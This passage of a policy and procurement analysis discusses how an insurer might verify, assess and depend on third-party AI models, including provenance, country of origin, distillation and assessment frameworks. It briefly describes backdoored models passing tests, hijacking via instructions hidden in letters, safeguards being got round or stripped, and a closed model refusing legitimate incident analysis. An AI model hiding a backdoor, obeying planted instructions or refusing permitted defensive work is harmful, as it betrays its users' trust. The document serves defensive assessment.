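Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, gave stronger evidence. Many services don't provide them. Small numerical differences between machines can also change them, so the tester has to allow some tolerance.

All these comparisons need a reference. A customer that buys a closed model through an intermediary can use the developer's own service as the reference. A customer that buys directly from the developer has only the service's earlier answers, which can show that the service has changed but not that it ever ran the model described in the system card.

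**Hardware attestation** could close this gap. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, or alter without being detected. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Anyone can calculate the expected hash if the weights are open. For closed weights, an assessor such as METR could publish the hash of the version it examined, so that customers could check that they were using the same one. The guarantee depends on the hardware being secure, and it covers filters and hidden prompts only if the provider includes them in the measurement.

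A cryptographic proof does not rely on the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype in which a provider commits to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given response. The obstacle is the overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times.

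That rules out proving every answer, but spot checks might be affordable. If a provider substituted another model for 5% of answers, 59 proofs of randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of catching it:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Even if each proof took 95 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, 59 proofs would take about as much as 5,600 answers, less than 3% of the 200,000 the insurer needs in a year. The provider would have to commit to its model before learning which answers the insurer had chosen for proof. Even a perfect proof, like a valid signature, would not show that the model is safe.

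### Data, silent updates and withdrawal

Leaving operational control with the provider is a risk even when the provider is honest and the model is good. The most immediate concern is data. Encrypting the insurer's letters in transit doesn't hide them from the provider, because ordinary servers have to decrypt the letters to process them. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps prompts, who may read them and whether the provider can train on them. Quick deletion can conflict with safety monitoring. Anthropic, for example, analyses patterns of misuse after the event, which requires some record of use. The insurer can limit the exposure by removing names and policy numbers before sending a letter.

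Updates can cause problems even if the new version is no worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). On a set of programming problems, 52% of the March version's answers ran without editing, compared with 10% of the June version's, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer would have deleted the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed. A customer that had pinned the March version could have found the problem before switching.

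No contract term would have helped in June 2026, when a government order took two commercial models offline. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, with immediate effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

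The government has not published the order. Reuters saw the letter, and Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) summarises the concern in the letter that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

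Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under the act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this directive unprecedented, so customers had little reason to expect it.

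The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested Fable 5 on coding in early June therefore had to test the service again, paying particular attention to the tasks that now went to Opus.

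Restrictions on access extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, AP (2026) reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers.

An insurer that relied on Fable 5 to summarise 200,000 letters a year would have had to summarise nearly 10,000 of them some other way during the 18 days of controls. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advises organisations to plan for models becoming unavailable. The investor newsletter Silicon Sands News suggests measuring how many days it takes to move a working process to another model family at acceptable quality. An organisation can find this out only by trying the move.

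The cheapest fallback is often an older model from the same provider. This would have worked under the order, which left Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models running, but it fails if all of the provider's models become unavailable. A second provider protects against that. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers also protects against a general restriction on hosted models, although a law or licence could still forbid its use. The insurer should run the same hijacking and summary tests on its chosen fallback as on the main model, and do so in advance, because it will be under pressure to skip them during an outage.

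## How much should the developer's identity and country count?

Many governments treat a model's country of origin as a risk in its own right. On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep such models out of US federal systems. An insurer has to decide how much country of origin should count in its own choice of model.

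### The case for weighing origin heavily

The chairmen write that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. There is good evidence that developers influence how a model behaves. DeepSeek-R1 refused requests about Falun Gong even when CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Chinese models on local servers still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre.

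The next premise is that some developers answer to a government with hostile aims. China's government certainly influences models' outputs. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a developer must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model passes strict content controls before offering it to the public there. These rules are evidence of censorship, but they are not evidence that the government would take the much more serious step of ordering a developer to plant a backdoor in models for foreign customers.

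US officials don't always wait for evidence of sabotage. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law compelled cooperation with the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to users' computers. This precedent applies better to a hosted Chinese service than to a downloaded model, whose weights have no such access when kept on an isolated machine.

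Good test results might answer these worries if tests were reliable enough. The committees' fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and War on the Rocks warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks. Tests can miss a hidden trigger, but this is true of models from any country. War on the Rocks also cites 352,000 suspicious files that the security company Protect AI found on Hugging Face. Anyone can upload files there, so the count is a reason to scan every download, but it is weak evidence about China.

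Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' evidence for the finding. One item is research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects, which a tester could easily miss. Another is that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.AI) from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This matters a lot for national security, but attackers can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too. Neither item shows that a developer planted a backdoor. The committees' report also has a classified annex, which an adopter can't assess.

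The last premise is that an embedded model is costly to replace. The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that dependence gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

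If all four premises hold, an organisation has a reason to avoid a model even if it passes every test. By the time anyone discovers a problem, the model may be too deeply embedded to remove quickly.

### Evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The committees investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from three companies, which they describe as illustrative. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives many of the details.

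Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has not paid any Chinese developer and has no commercial agreement with one. The committees acknowledge that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the model on American servers.

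DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. So the comparison with Huawei seems reasonable for the embedded model and exaggerated for the rest. These are DoorDash's own estimates, and nobody has tested them by making the switch.

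The case of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, shows how a model can be harder to trace than a radio on a mast. Until an outside developer identified Moonshot's weights in Anysphere's Composer 2, a Cursor customer that had banned Chinese models could have broken its own rule without knowing. None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's (2026) request for comment for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

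This problem extends beyond three companies because Chinese models are widely used. According to the committees, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Download counts overstate use, since one engineer can download a model many times and never deploy it, while spending figures understate it because the weights are free to download.

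Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the committees' report calls for a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. An adopter can ask for both without sharing the committees' view of China. The proposed bans go much further and would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

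Such bans need to define "Chinese-developed". A definition based only on the company that releases a model would allow Composer 2, while one that also considered the origin of the weights would exclude it, along with the NVIDIA models that started from Qwen. This is already a practical problem. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) welcomes an October order that bans DeepSeek technology from all federal civilian agencies' systems. A supplier to those agencies would need to find out whether the order covers AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA released but trained from one of DeepSeek's distilled models.

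### Several risks under one label

Chang and colleagues had answered this kind of argument in their August paper comparing Nemotron models with Qwen. They write that labelling a model with a single country of origin merges several distinct risks. The label can be too broad, because the foreign publisher of a downloaded model may be unable to access it, update it or receive user data. It can also be too narrow, because a domestic company may release a model built on foreign weights.

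They therefore match each concern to the evidence relevant to it. The last column below applies their scheme to an insurer that runs Chimera on its own isolated servers.

| Concern | Evidence needed | What this means for Chimera |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access, data theft, interruption or legal pressure on the operator | Who hosts and owns the service, who can update it, and what data leaves it | DeepSeek and TNG have no access, so their home countries matter little here |
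| Inherited flaws and behaviour | Lineage, training data, teacher models, file inspection and behavioural tests | All the weights descend from DeepSeek's, so the concern remains |
| Dependence | Critical upstream models, data, infrastructure and licences, and the time needed to replace them | The insurer can keep its copy, but nobody has promised it a better version |
| Sanctions and procurement rules | The legal identity and country of the companies involved | The insurer has to check the law, because no technical test can settle this |

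The developer's country matters directly only in the last row, and even there the details matter. For example, Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts exports to a company and doesn't ban the use of its models.

Downloading a model also changes how a company depends on the model's developer. If Beijing restricted overseas access to China's best models, as it has reportedly considered doing, Airbnb's existing copies would keep working. Future licences are a more likely problem. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that offers models as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. An insurer that rents Kimi K3 from a large American cloud provider could therefore depend on an agreement between the provider and Moonshot that the insurer has never seen.

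Chang and colleagues don't recommend particular restrictions. Cisco and VAIL both make fingerprinting tools, so they have an interest in persuading adopters to look for technical evidence. Their separation of the risks is still sound, and the committees' own remark about US hosting supports it.

But separating the risks doesn't make the developer's identity irrelevant to inherited behaviour. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a backdoor, and let m be the chance that a backdoored model passes all the tests. If a clean model always passes, the probability of a backdoor after a pass is:

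(p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose the insurer distrusts a developer enough to set p, the probability that the model has a backdoor, at 1%, and the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. A backdoored model has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests, so a pass lowers p only to 0.99%.

An ordinary flaw is much easier to test for than a hidden backdoor. If the insurer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time, 20 clean answers reduce that chance to about 1.5%. The developer's identity should therefore count for a good deal when the insurer is worried about a deliberate, well-hidden backdoor, and for little when it can measure the problem.

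Nobody has a reliable value of p for DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other developer. The insurer has to judge it from the developer's motives, its government's legal powers and the effort an attack would take. The insurer has more control over the possible damage. A 1% chance of a backdoor may be acceptable if a clerk checks every summary and the model can't reach the internet, but it would be alarming in an agent that approves payments. The insurer should apply whatever value it picks to every developer that contributed weights, because rebranding a model doesn't remove a backdoor.

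### Distillation across borders

A model developed in one country can be trained on the outputs of models from another. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models at industrial scale, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and alleges that they took billions of tokens from American models, partly through intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests.

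| Developer | American models it allegedly distilled | Its own models that benefited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o; Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2; Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | The Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Step 4 |

The sixth company is Z.AI, which allegedly distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

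If the accusations are right, Chimera has Chinese weights but was trained partly on the outputs of American models, so calling it simply Chinese leaves out part of its history. Alibaba allegedly aimed, among other things, to improve customer-service dialogue. Airbnb uses Qwen models for this kind of work, although its versions may predate the alleged campaign.

The agencies also advise American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, so that they are less useful as training data. A Chinese developer might train a model on the altered answers and publish it, and an American company might then download a model with flaws caused by an American defence against distillation. The advisory doesn't report a case of this, but the possibility is a good reason to test a student model for more than the political biases of its developer's country.

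The advisory is unusually specific, but at least some of its details can't be right as written. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models distilled. DeepSeek may have used Sonnet 4.5 later for another model, but R1 came out in January 2025 and can't have been trained on its outputs.

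The timing also casts doubt on the claim about Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left about 18 days for distillation. *Regulate, Don't Ban* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who concluded that "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models and attributes its abilities to the company's own innovations.

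SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reported in late July that Anthropic had not said it had evidence linking Kimi K3 to Fable. But Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. Both this accusation and Lambert's doubts could be right, since Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models but had too little time to use Fable.

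Chinese officials rejected the advisory in general terms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation, but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry did not address the claims about individual companies (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). As of 10 September, the companies were not known to have publicly rebutted those claims either.

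An adopter that can't settle this dispute can still record it in a bill of materials. The one for Kimi K3 could list Fable 5 as an alleged teacher, name the agencies as the source and note Moonshot's denial. This entry would matter if the US government acted on the allegations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes legislation that a House committee advanced in April. It would create a public list of entities responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against those entities. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called later threats of sanctions "AI hegemony".

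### Between a ban and doing nothing

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026, takes the threat from Chinese models seriously but expects an outright ban to fail. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The article proposes three steps:

1. The government tests Chinese models promptly and publishes the results, preferably with allies, as CAISI and UK AISI did for Kimi K3.
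2. NIST turns the tests into voluntary standards with thresholds for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment. Cloud providers and large customers adopt them first, and federal contracts later require them.
3. The Commerce Department uses the results to restrict particular developers, models or uses.

The article estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year. It also warns adopters not to assume that a cloud provider has already tested a model. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

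The second step is the weak point. The article calls both hijacking and the presence of backdoors measurable. Hijacking is fairly easy to measure, but no current test can show that a model has no backdoors. A model that met the standard would have fewer ordinary flaws, but the original reason to distrust its developer would be almost as strong as before. The article doesn't claim that origin stops mattering, and it also supports restrictions based on a developer's ties to Chinese security services and stronger export controls to slow China's developers down.

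*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes using the same tests for every capable model, American or Chinese, and allowing any model that passes them to enter the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Those are sensible priorities for a regulator, but a model could pass all three tests and still be easy to hijack with instructions hidden in a claims letter, so the insurer would need its own tests under either proposal.

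Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, made the technology industry's case for open weights. More than 25 companies signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The letter argues that open weights give customers control over their data, protect them from dependence on one vendor and let many researchers look for flaws. It adds that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It defends distillation as a common technique, but accepts that large-scale covert extraction raises legitimate concerns and calls for targeted legal measures against it.

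These are good arguments for open weights, but they don't directly answer the worry about origin, since the letter never mentions China. Outside researchers can inspect weights, but they can't yet reliably detect backdoors in them. Many signatories also gain from cheap open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and DoorDash, one of the companies the committees investigated, signed too. CrowdStrike also signed, so it evidently didn't see its findings about R1 as a reason to restrict open weights in general.

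A strict ban on a country's models could leave an organisation without a tool it needs. While responding to the July intrusion, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own servers, so it didn't have to send details of the intrusion to China. One incident doesn't show that Chinese models are safe, and an equally permissive American model might have worked as well. But before an organisation bans a whole country's models, it should check that it has others that can do the same work.

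### An American developer as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can distrust a developer from its own country. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

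Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

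The majority's reasoning closely resembles the first premise of the case against Chinese models, that whoever develops a model can shape what it does. Here the government worried about the developer's own influence, with no foreign state behind it. The premise is plausible for any developer, but how much it matters depends on what the customer wants to do with the model. For example, a military that wants no limits on its use of a model has a conflict with Anthropic, while an insurer that uses one to summarise letters does not.

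The designation is also weak evidence about Claude's behaviour. It isn't based on a backdoor or a failed hijacking test, so the insurer shouldn't lower its estimate of the model's quality because of it. A defence contractor still has to consider the designation, because it could affect the contractor's right to use Claude for Pentagon work.

Chinese organisations face the same question about American models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance. A developer can therefore pose different risks to different adopters. A multinational insurer may need separate assessments for its New York and Shanghai offices, even if both plan to use the same model for the same letters.

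## Which assessment frameworks have been proposed?

If the insurer's two offices are to assess the same model separately, they need a shared method. An assessment framework provides one by listing the evidence to collect, the order to collect it in and the result to produce. General frameworks for AI include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that organisations mainly use these to govern their own systems, and that the NIST framework is still quite broad. The NIST framework therefore gives the insurer little help in deciding whether to accept a particular file with 671 billion parameters.

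More specific frameworks differ mostly in where the assessor starts. Microsoft and NVIDIA start with the harms a model could cause, cyber security agencies with the parts of the supply chain, and asset-centric threat modelling with the things worth protecting. Kim and colleagues start with the people who build and use the system. The starting point affects which problems the assessor is likely to overlook.

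### Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a joint paper for organisations that run downloaded models themselves. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced it on Microsoft's behalf. The paper has five categories of risk, which it divides into 30 more specific types. The examples below are for the insurer's claims model and do not come from the paper:

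- **Cybersecurity:** a hidden instruction in a letter makes the model send files to a stranger.
- **Data protection:** a summary reveals one claimant's medical details to another.
- **Content:** the model gives a claimant dangerous advice.
- **Human and AI interaction:** clerks trust the summaries so much that they stop reading the letters.
- **Bias:** the model summarises some groups' claims less favourably than others'.

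These categories describe harms, not their causes. A single backdoor could cause harm in several categories, and an assessor who used only the list might never ask where the file came from. The paper addresses this with a separate rule, "establish provenance before behavior". Markovic reports the reasoning that tests show only how a file behaves and can't establish what it is, however many an organisation runs.

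Much of the useful evidence about a model comes from other people. The insurer's own test results apply to the file it tested, but to also use CrowdStrike's findings on R1 or a report of somebody else's incident, the insurer has to know how its file relates to the model those people examined. More testing won't show how they're related, since a backdoored copy can pass the same tests as the original.

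Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the publisher's signature on a model. If there is none, they advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk. This is more practical than rejecting every unsigned model, because the insurer can still use one for low-risk work.

The rule also saves money. Suppose a fraction r₁ of candidate files fail the identity check, which costs c₁, and a fraction r₂ fail the behavioural tests, which cost c₂. If the organisation stops at the first failure and the two kinds of failure are independent, checking identity first is cheaper on average when

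r₁ > r₂ × (c₁ / c₂)

If the identity check takes ten minutes, the tests take 80 working hours, and half the candidates fail the tests, the right-hand side is about 0.001. The insurer would save time by checking identity first even if the check rejected only slightly more than one file in 1,000. Safety is a stronger reason to check identity first, because malicious code in a model's files can run as soon as the tester loads them.

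The same argument doesn't extend to the rest of a model's history. Microsoft and NVIDIA's rule covers only whether the file is genuine, a small part of development provenance. The insurer might need weeks of correspondence with a supplier to find out which teacher model wrote the training answers, whereas a few test questions would have exposed any of the broken compressed models that Patodiya found. The insurer should therefore verify and scan the files, run a short test of competence, and only then investigate the harder questions about the model's origins.

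According to Markovic, the paper presents risk as a product of the model, its use and the safeguards around it. The paper doesn't treat open weights as dangerous in themselves. Its main warning, like Cooley's, is that an organisation that runs an open-weight model may have to supply the controls itself.

### Model Risk Bench

A taxonomy of 30 risks is more useful if the assessor can measure them. NVIDIA has introduced Model Risk Bench, a suite of tests and tools that builds on its work with Microsoft. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 1 December, describes a cycle in which an organisation chooses a model, tests it, trains it further to reduce its weaknesses, and retests it.

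The suite combines evidence about behaviour with evidence about provenance. Cisco contributed models and tools, some for tracing a model's origins and others for code security, tool calls, personal information and harmful content. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on a monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent in a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. NVIDIA hopes this will allow more precise intervention than a refusal.

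Adopters still have to connect the evidence about a model's provenance with the evidence about its behaviour. For example, if Cisco's tool indicates that a model descends from R1, they could add prompts about Tibet and Falun Gong to their tests.

Some of the risks in the taxonomy had no public test, so Scale AI, which customises models for businesses and government agencies, wrote new ones (*Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*, 2026). Each test pairs a harmful request that the model should decline with a similar legitimate one that it should complete. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the harmful requests and none on the legitimate ones, a failure that a single refusal rate would hide.

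Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open-weight model on an isolated network. The analyst asks for a summary of public reports about an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause such an accident and calls it a training exercise. The insurer could write similar pairs of requests, such as one to summarise a letter describing how a fire started, followed by one asking how to start a fire that an investigator would take for an accident.

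Scale AI further trained NVIDIA's Nemotron models to make them safer in four of the taxonomy's risk areas, and measured their results on both halves of each test before and after. Scale AI reports that each round of training needed little computing power and that the models kept their general abilities. This is evidence that the tests can guide improvements to a model, but weaker evidence that the improved model is safe in use, because Scale AI also wrote the tests and a model can improve on the tested kind of request without improving on others.

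Further training also produces a new file, so the adopter has to establish the file's identity again and repeat even tests the training was not meant to affect, such as those for hijacking.

The contributors have commercial interests in the project. NVIDIA develops the Nemotron models, Scale AI sells further training, and Cisco sells security products. Their tests may still be good, and because the suite is open, outsiders can run them on other models. But adopters should be wary of treating a risk as unimportant just because no contributor has a product for it.

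### The supply chain, part by part

The Australian Signals Directorate and allied cyber agencies instead divide the AI and machine-learning supply chain into six components in their guidance: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An assessor can ask who controls each component and what could go wrong with it. The table does this for an insurer that runs Chimera on its own isolated servers.

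| Component | Who controls it | What the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | DeepSeek, which selected it, and everybody whose text DeepSeek collected | Very little |
| Models | DeepSeek trained the parents and TNG merged them | The files' hashes, and TNG's account of the merge |
| Software | The developers of the program that runs the weights | The version, the signature and known vulnerabilities |
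| Infrastructure | The insurer | Access rights and network connections |
| Hardware | The manufacturer and the insurer | Whether the tests ran on the same kind of processor as the live system |
| Third-party services | Nobody, as long as the model runs in isolation | Whether anything on the machine contacts an outside service |

A list of components raises questions that a list of harms does not. The 2022 torchtriton attack came through a software package, so an assessor who looked only at what a model might say or do could have missed it. CertiK's hardware-dependent backdoor is another reason to look beyond the weights. The component list also makes it hard to overlook the training data, about which the insurer knows almost nothing.

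This approach is weaker when harm comes from a combination of parts, none of which is defective. For example, if a model follows an instruction hidden in a letter and the payment system pays out, the weights, software and servers may all be free of defects.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has also published a document on risks and controls for the AI supply chain. A list of controls is most useful when it names somebody who can apply each one. For example, if the insurer writes "signed model" in its plan but assigns nobody to verify the signature, the control has no effect. The insurer also can't apply this control if the publisher never signs the model.

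### Starting from what the organisation wants to protect

*Threat Modeling for AI*, published in May 2025, proposes an asset-centric method for systems that include AI agents. The assessor first identifies the organisation's assets, meaning anything whose theft, alteration or loss would matter. The insurer's assets include the claims letters, the payment system's credentials, the model's weights and the accuracy of the summaries. The assessor then works out how a flaw in each part of the system could affect each asset.

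The method was designed with components that nobody can inspect in mind. The assessor states what the organisation is assuming about them, so that other people can see the assumption and question it. This suits third-party models well, because an adopter makes many such assumptions whether or not it writes them down. For Chimera, the insurer might record these:

| Assumption | Assets that depend on it | What would cast doubt on it | What limits the damage if it is false |
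|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are the ones TNG published | All of them | A hash that does not match | The insurer doesn't load the file |
| Nobody planted a backdoor in any parent model | Summaries, letters, credentials | A report about R1, R1-0528 or V3-0324 | The model has no credentials and no internet access |
| The model ignores instructions in letters | Summaries, payments | A failed hijacking test | A clerk approves every payment |
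| The program that runs the model calculates correctly | Summaries | Worse results on a fixed set of old letters | The insurer returns to the previous version |

The last column is the most useful part of the table. The insurer can't prove that the parents have no backdoor, but it can arrange the system so that little could be stolen through one. If that column is empty for an assumption nobody can check, the insurer should probably not deploy the model in that role.

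An assessor can also use the written assumptions to tell when the model needs reassessing. If the insurer later connects Chimera to its email system, the model will have internet access and the second row will no longer be true. A framework based only on the model's files would not trigger a new review, because the weights have not changed.

The quality of the result depends on which assumptions the assessor thinks of. If nobody at the insurer knows that a document can carry instructions to a model, the third assumption will be missing from the table. A list of known threats, such as MITRE's ATLAS, helps fill such gaps. The method also doesn't provide probabilities, so an assumption that is false once in ten cases looks the same in the table as one that is false once in a million.

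### Examining how people built and introduced the system

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a much broader assessment, which they call assurance. The "third party" in their title is the assessor, who comes from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They define an audit as mainly an examination of a system's results after deployment. Assurance also covers how people produced those results, takes place throughout the system's life, and aims more at improvement than punishment.

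The assessor follows these steps:

1. Identify people in each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects.
2. Interview them about each stage of the system's life, from deciding what problem it should solve to monitoring it in use. A table of responsibilities helps the assessor decide which questions to put to whom.
3. Collect the data, source code, models and documents.
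4. Grade each topic twice, once for the process people followed and once for the outcome. The grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.
5. Write a report with an overall grade and recommendations, which come from the criteria for the next grade up.

Separate grades for process and outcome help because the two can differ. Take the topic of organisational feasibility, which is how well a system fits the way an organisation already works. Suppose the insurer's managers studied how clerks summarise letters, and everybody affected approved the change. The process would get a high grade. But if the clerks' summaries turned out better, cheaper and faster than the model's, the outcome would be Lagging. An assessor who looked only at the planning documents would miss this, and a list of security threats would not cover it.

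The overall grade has four levels, with wording borrowed from financial auditing:

- the assessor did not have enough access to carry out the evaluation;
- access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations;
- the system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice;
- the system meets best practice and the highest industry standards.

The lowest level is useful for third-party models because it reports a lack of access as a result. Many assessments leave a blank where the supplier didn't answer, and a reader may take the blank to mean that nothing was wrong. The insurer could interview its own managers and clerks about Chimera, but probably not DeepSeek's developers, and it couldn't obtain the training data. It could grade its own deployment and report inadequate access for the earlier stages.

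In other ways, the framework suits third-party models less well. Many stages concern choices that an adopter didn't make, such as how to sample and label data. The framework also weights all topics equally. This makes different kinds of system easier to compare, but a missing signature on an agent with access to payments could count for no more than a minor planning problem.

### Two pilots and six experts

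Kim and colleagues tested their framework more openly than most. They applied it to two real systems:

| | Document tagging | Housing assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A private company with more than 1,000 employees | A public agency with more than 1,000 employees |
| Purpose | Label business documents for later processing | Improve how the agency allocates housing help |
| People interviewed | 4 | 7, including end-users |
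| Status | Already withdrawn from use | In testing before deployment |

The researchers also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Three had experience at large financial services companies, two were lawyers at a large car manufacturer and one was a director at a non-profit. Each heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework, then discussed whether it had major gaps and how well it might work.

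Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, can be used in different kinds of organisation, and finds problems specific to each system. They also conclude that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. If a company has already withdrawn a system, as happened with the document tagging system, an assessment is too late to prevent harm from it and can only provide lessons for the next one.

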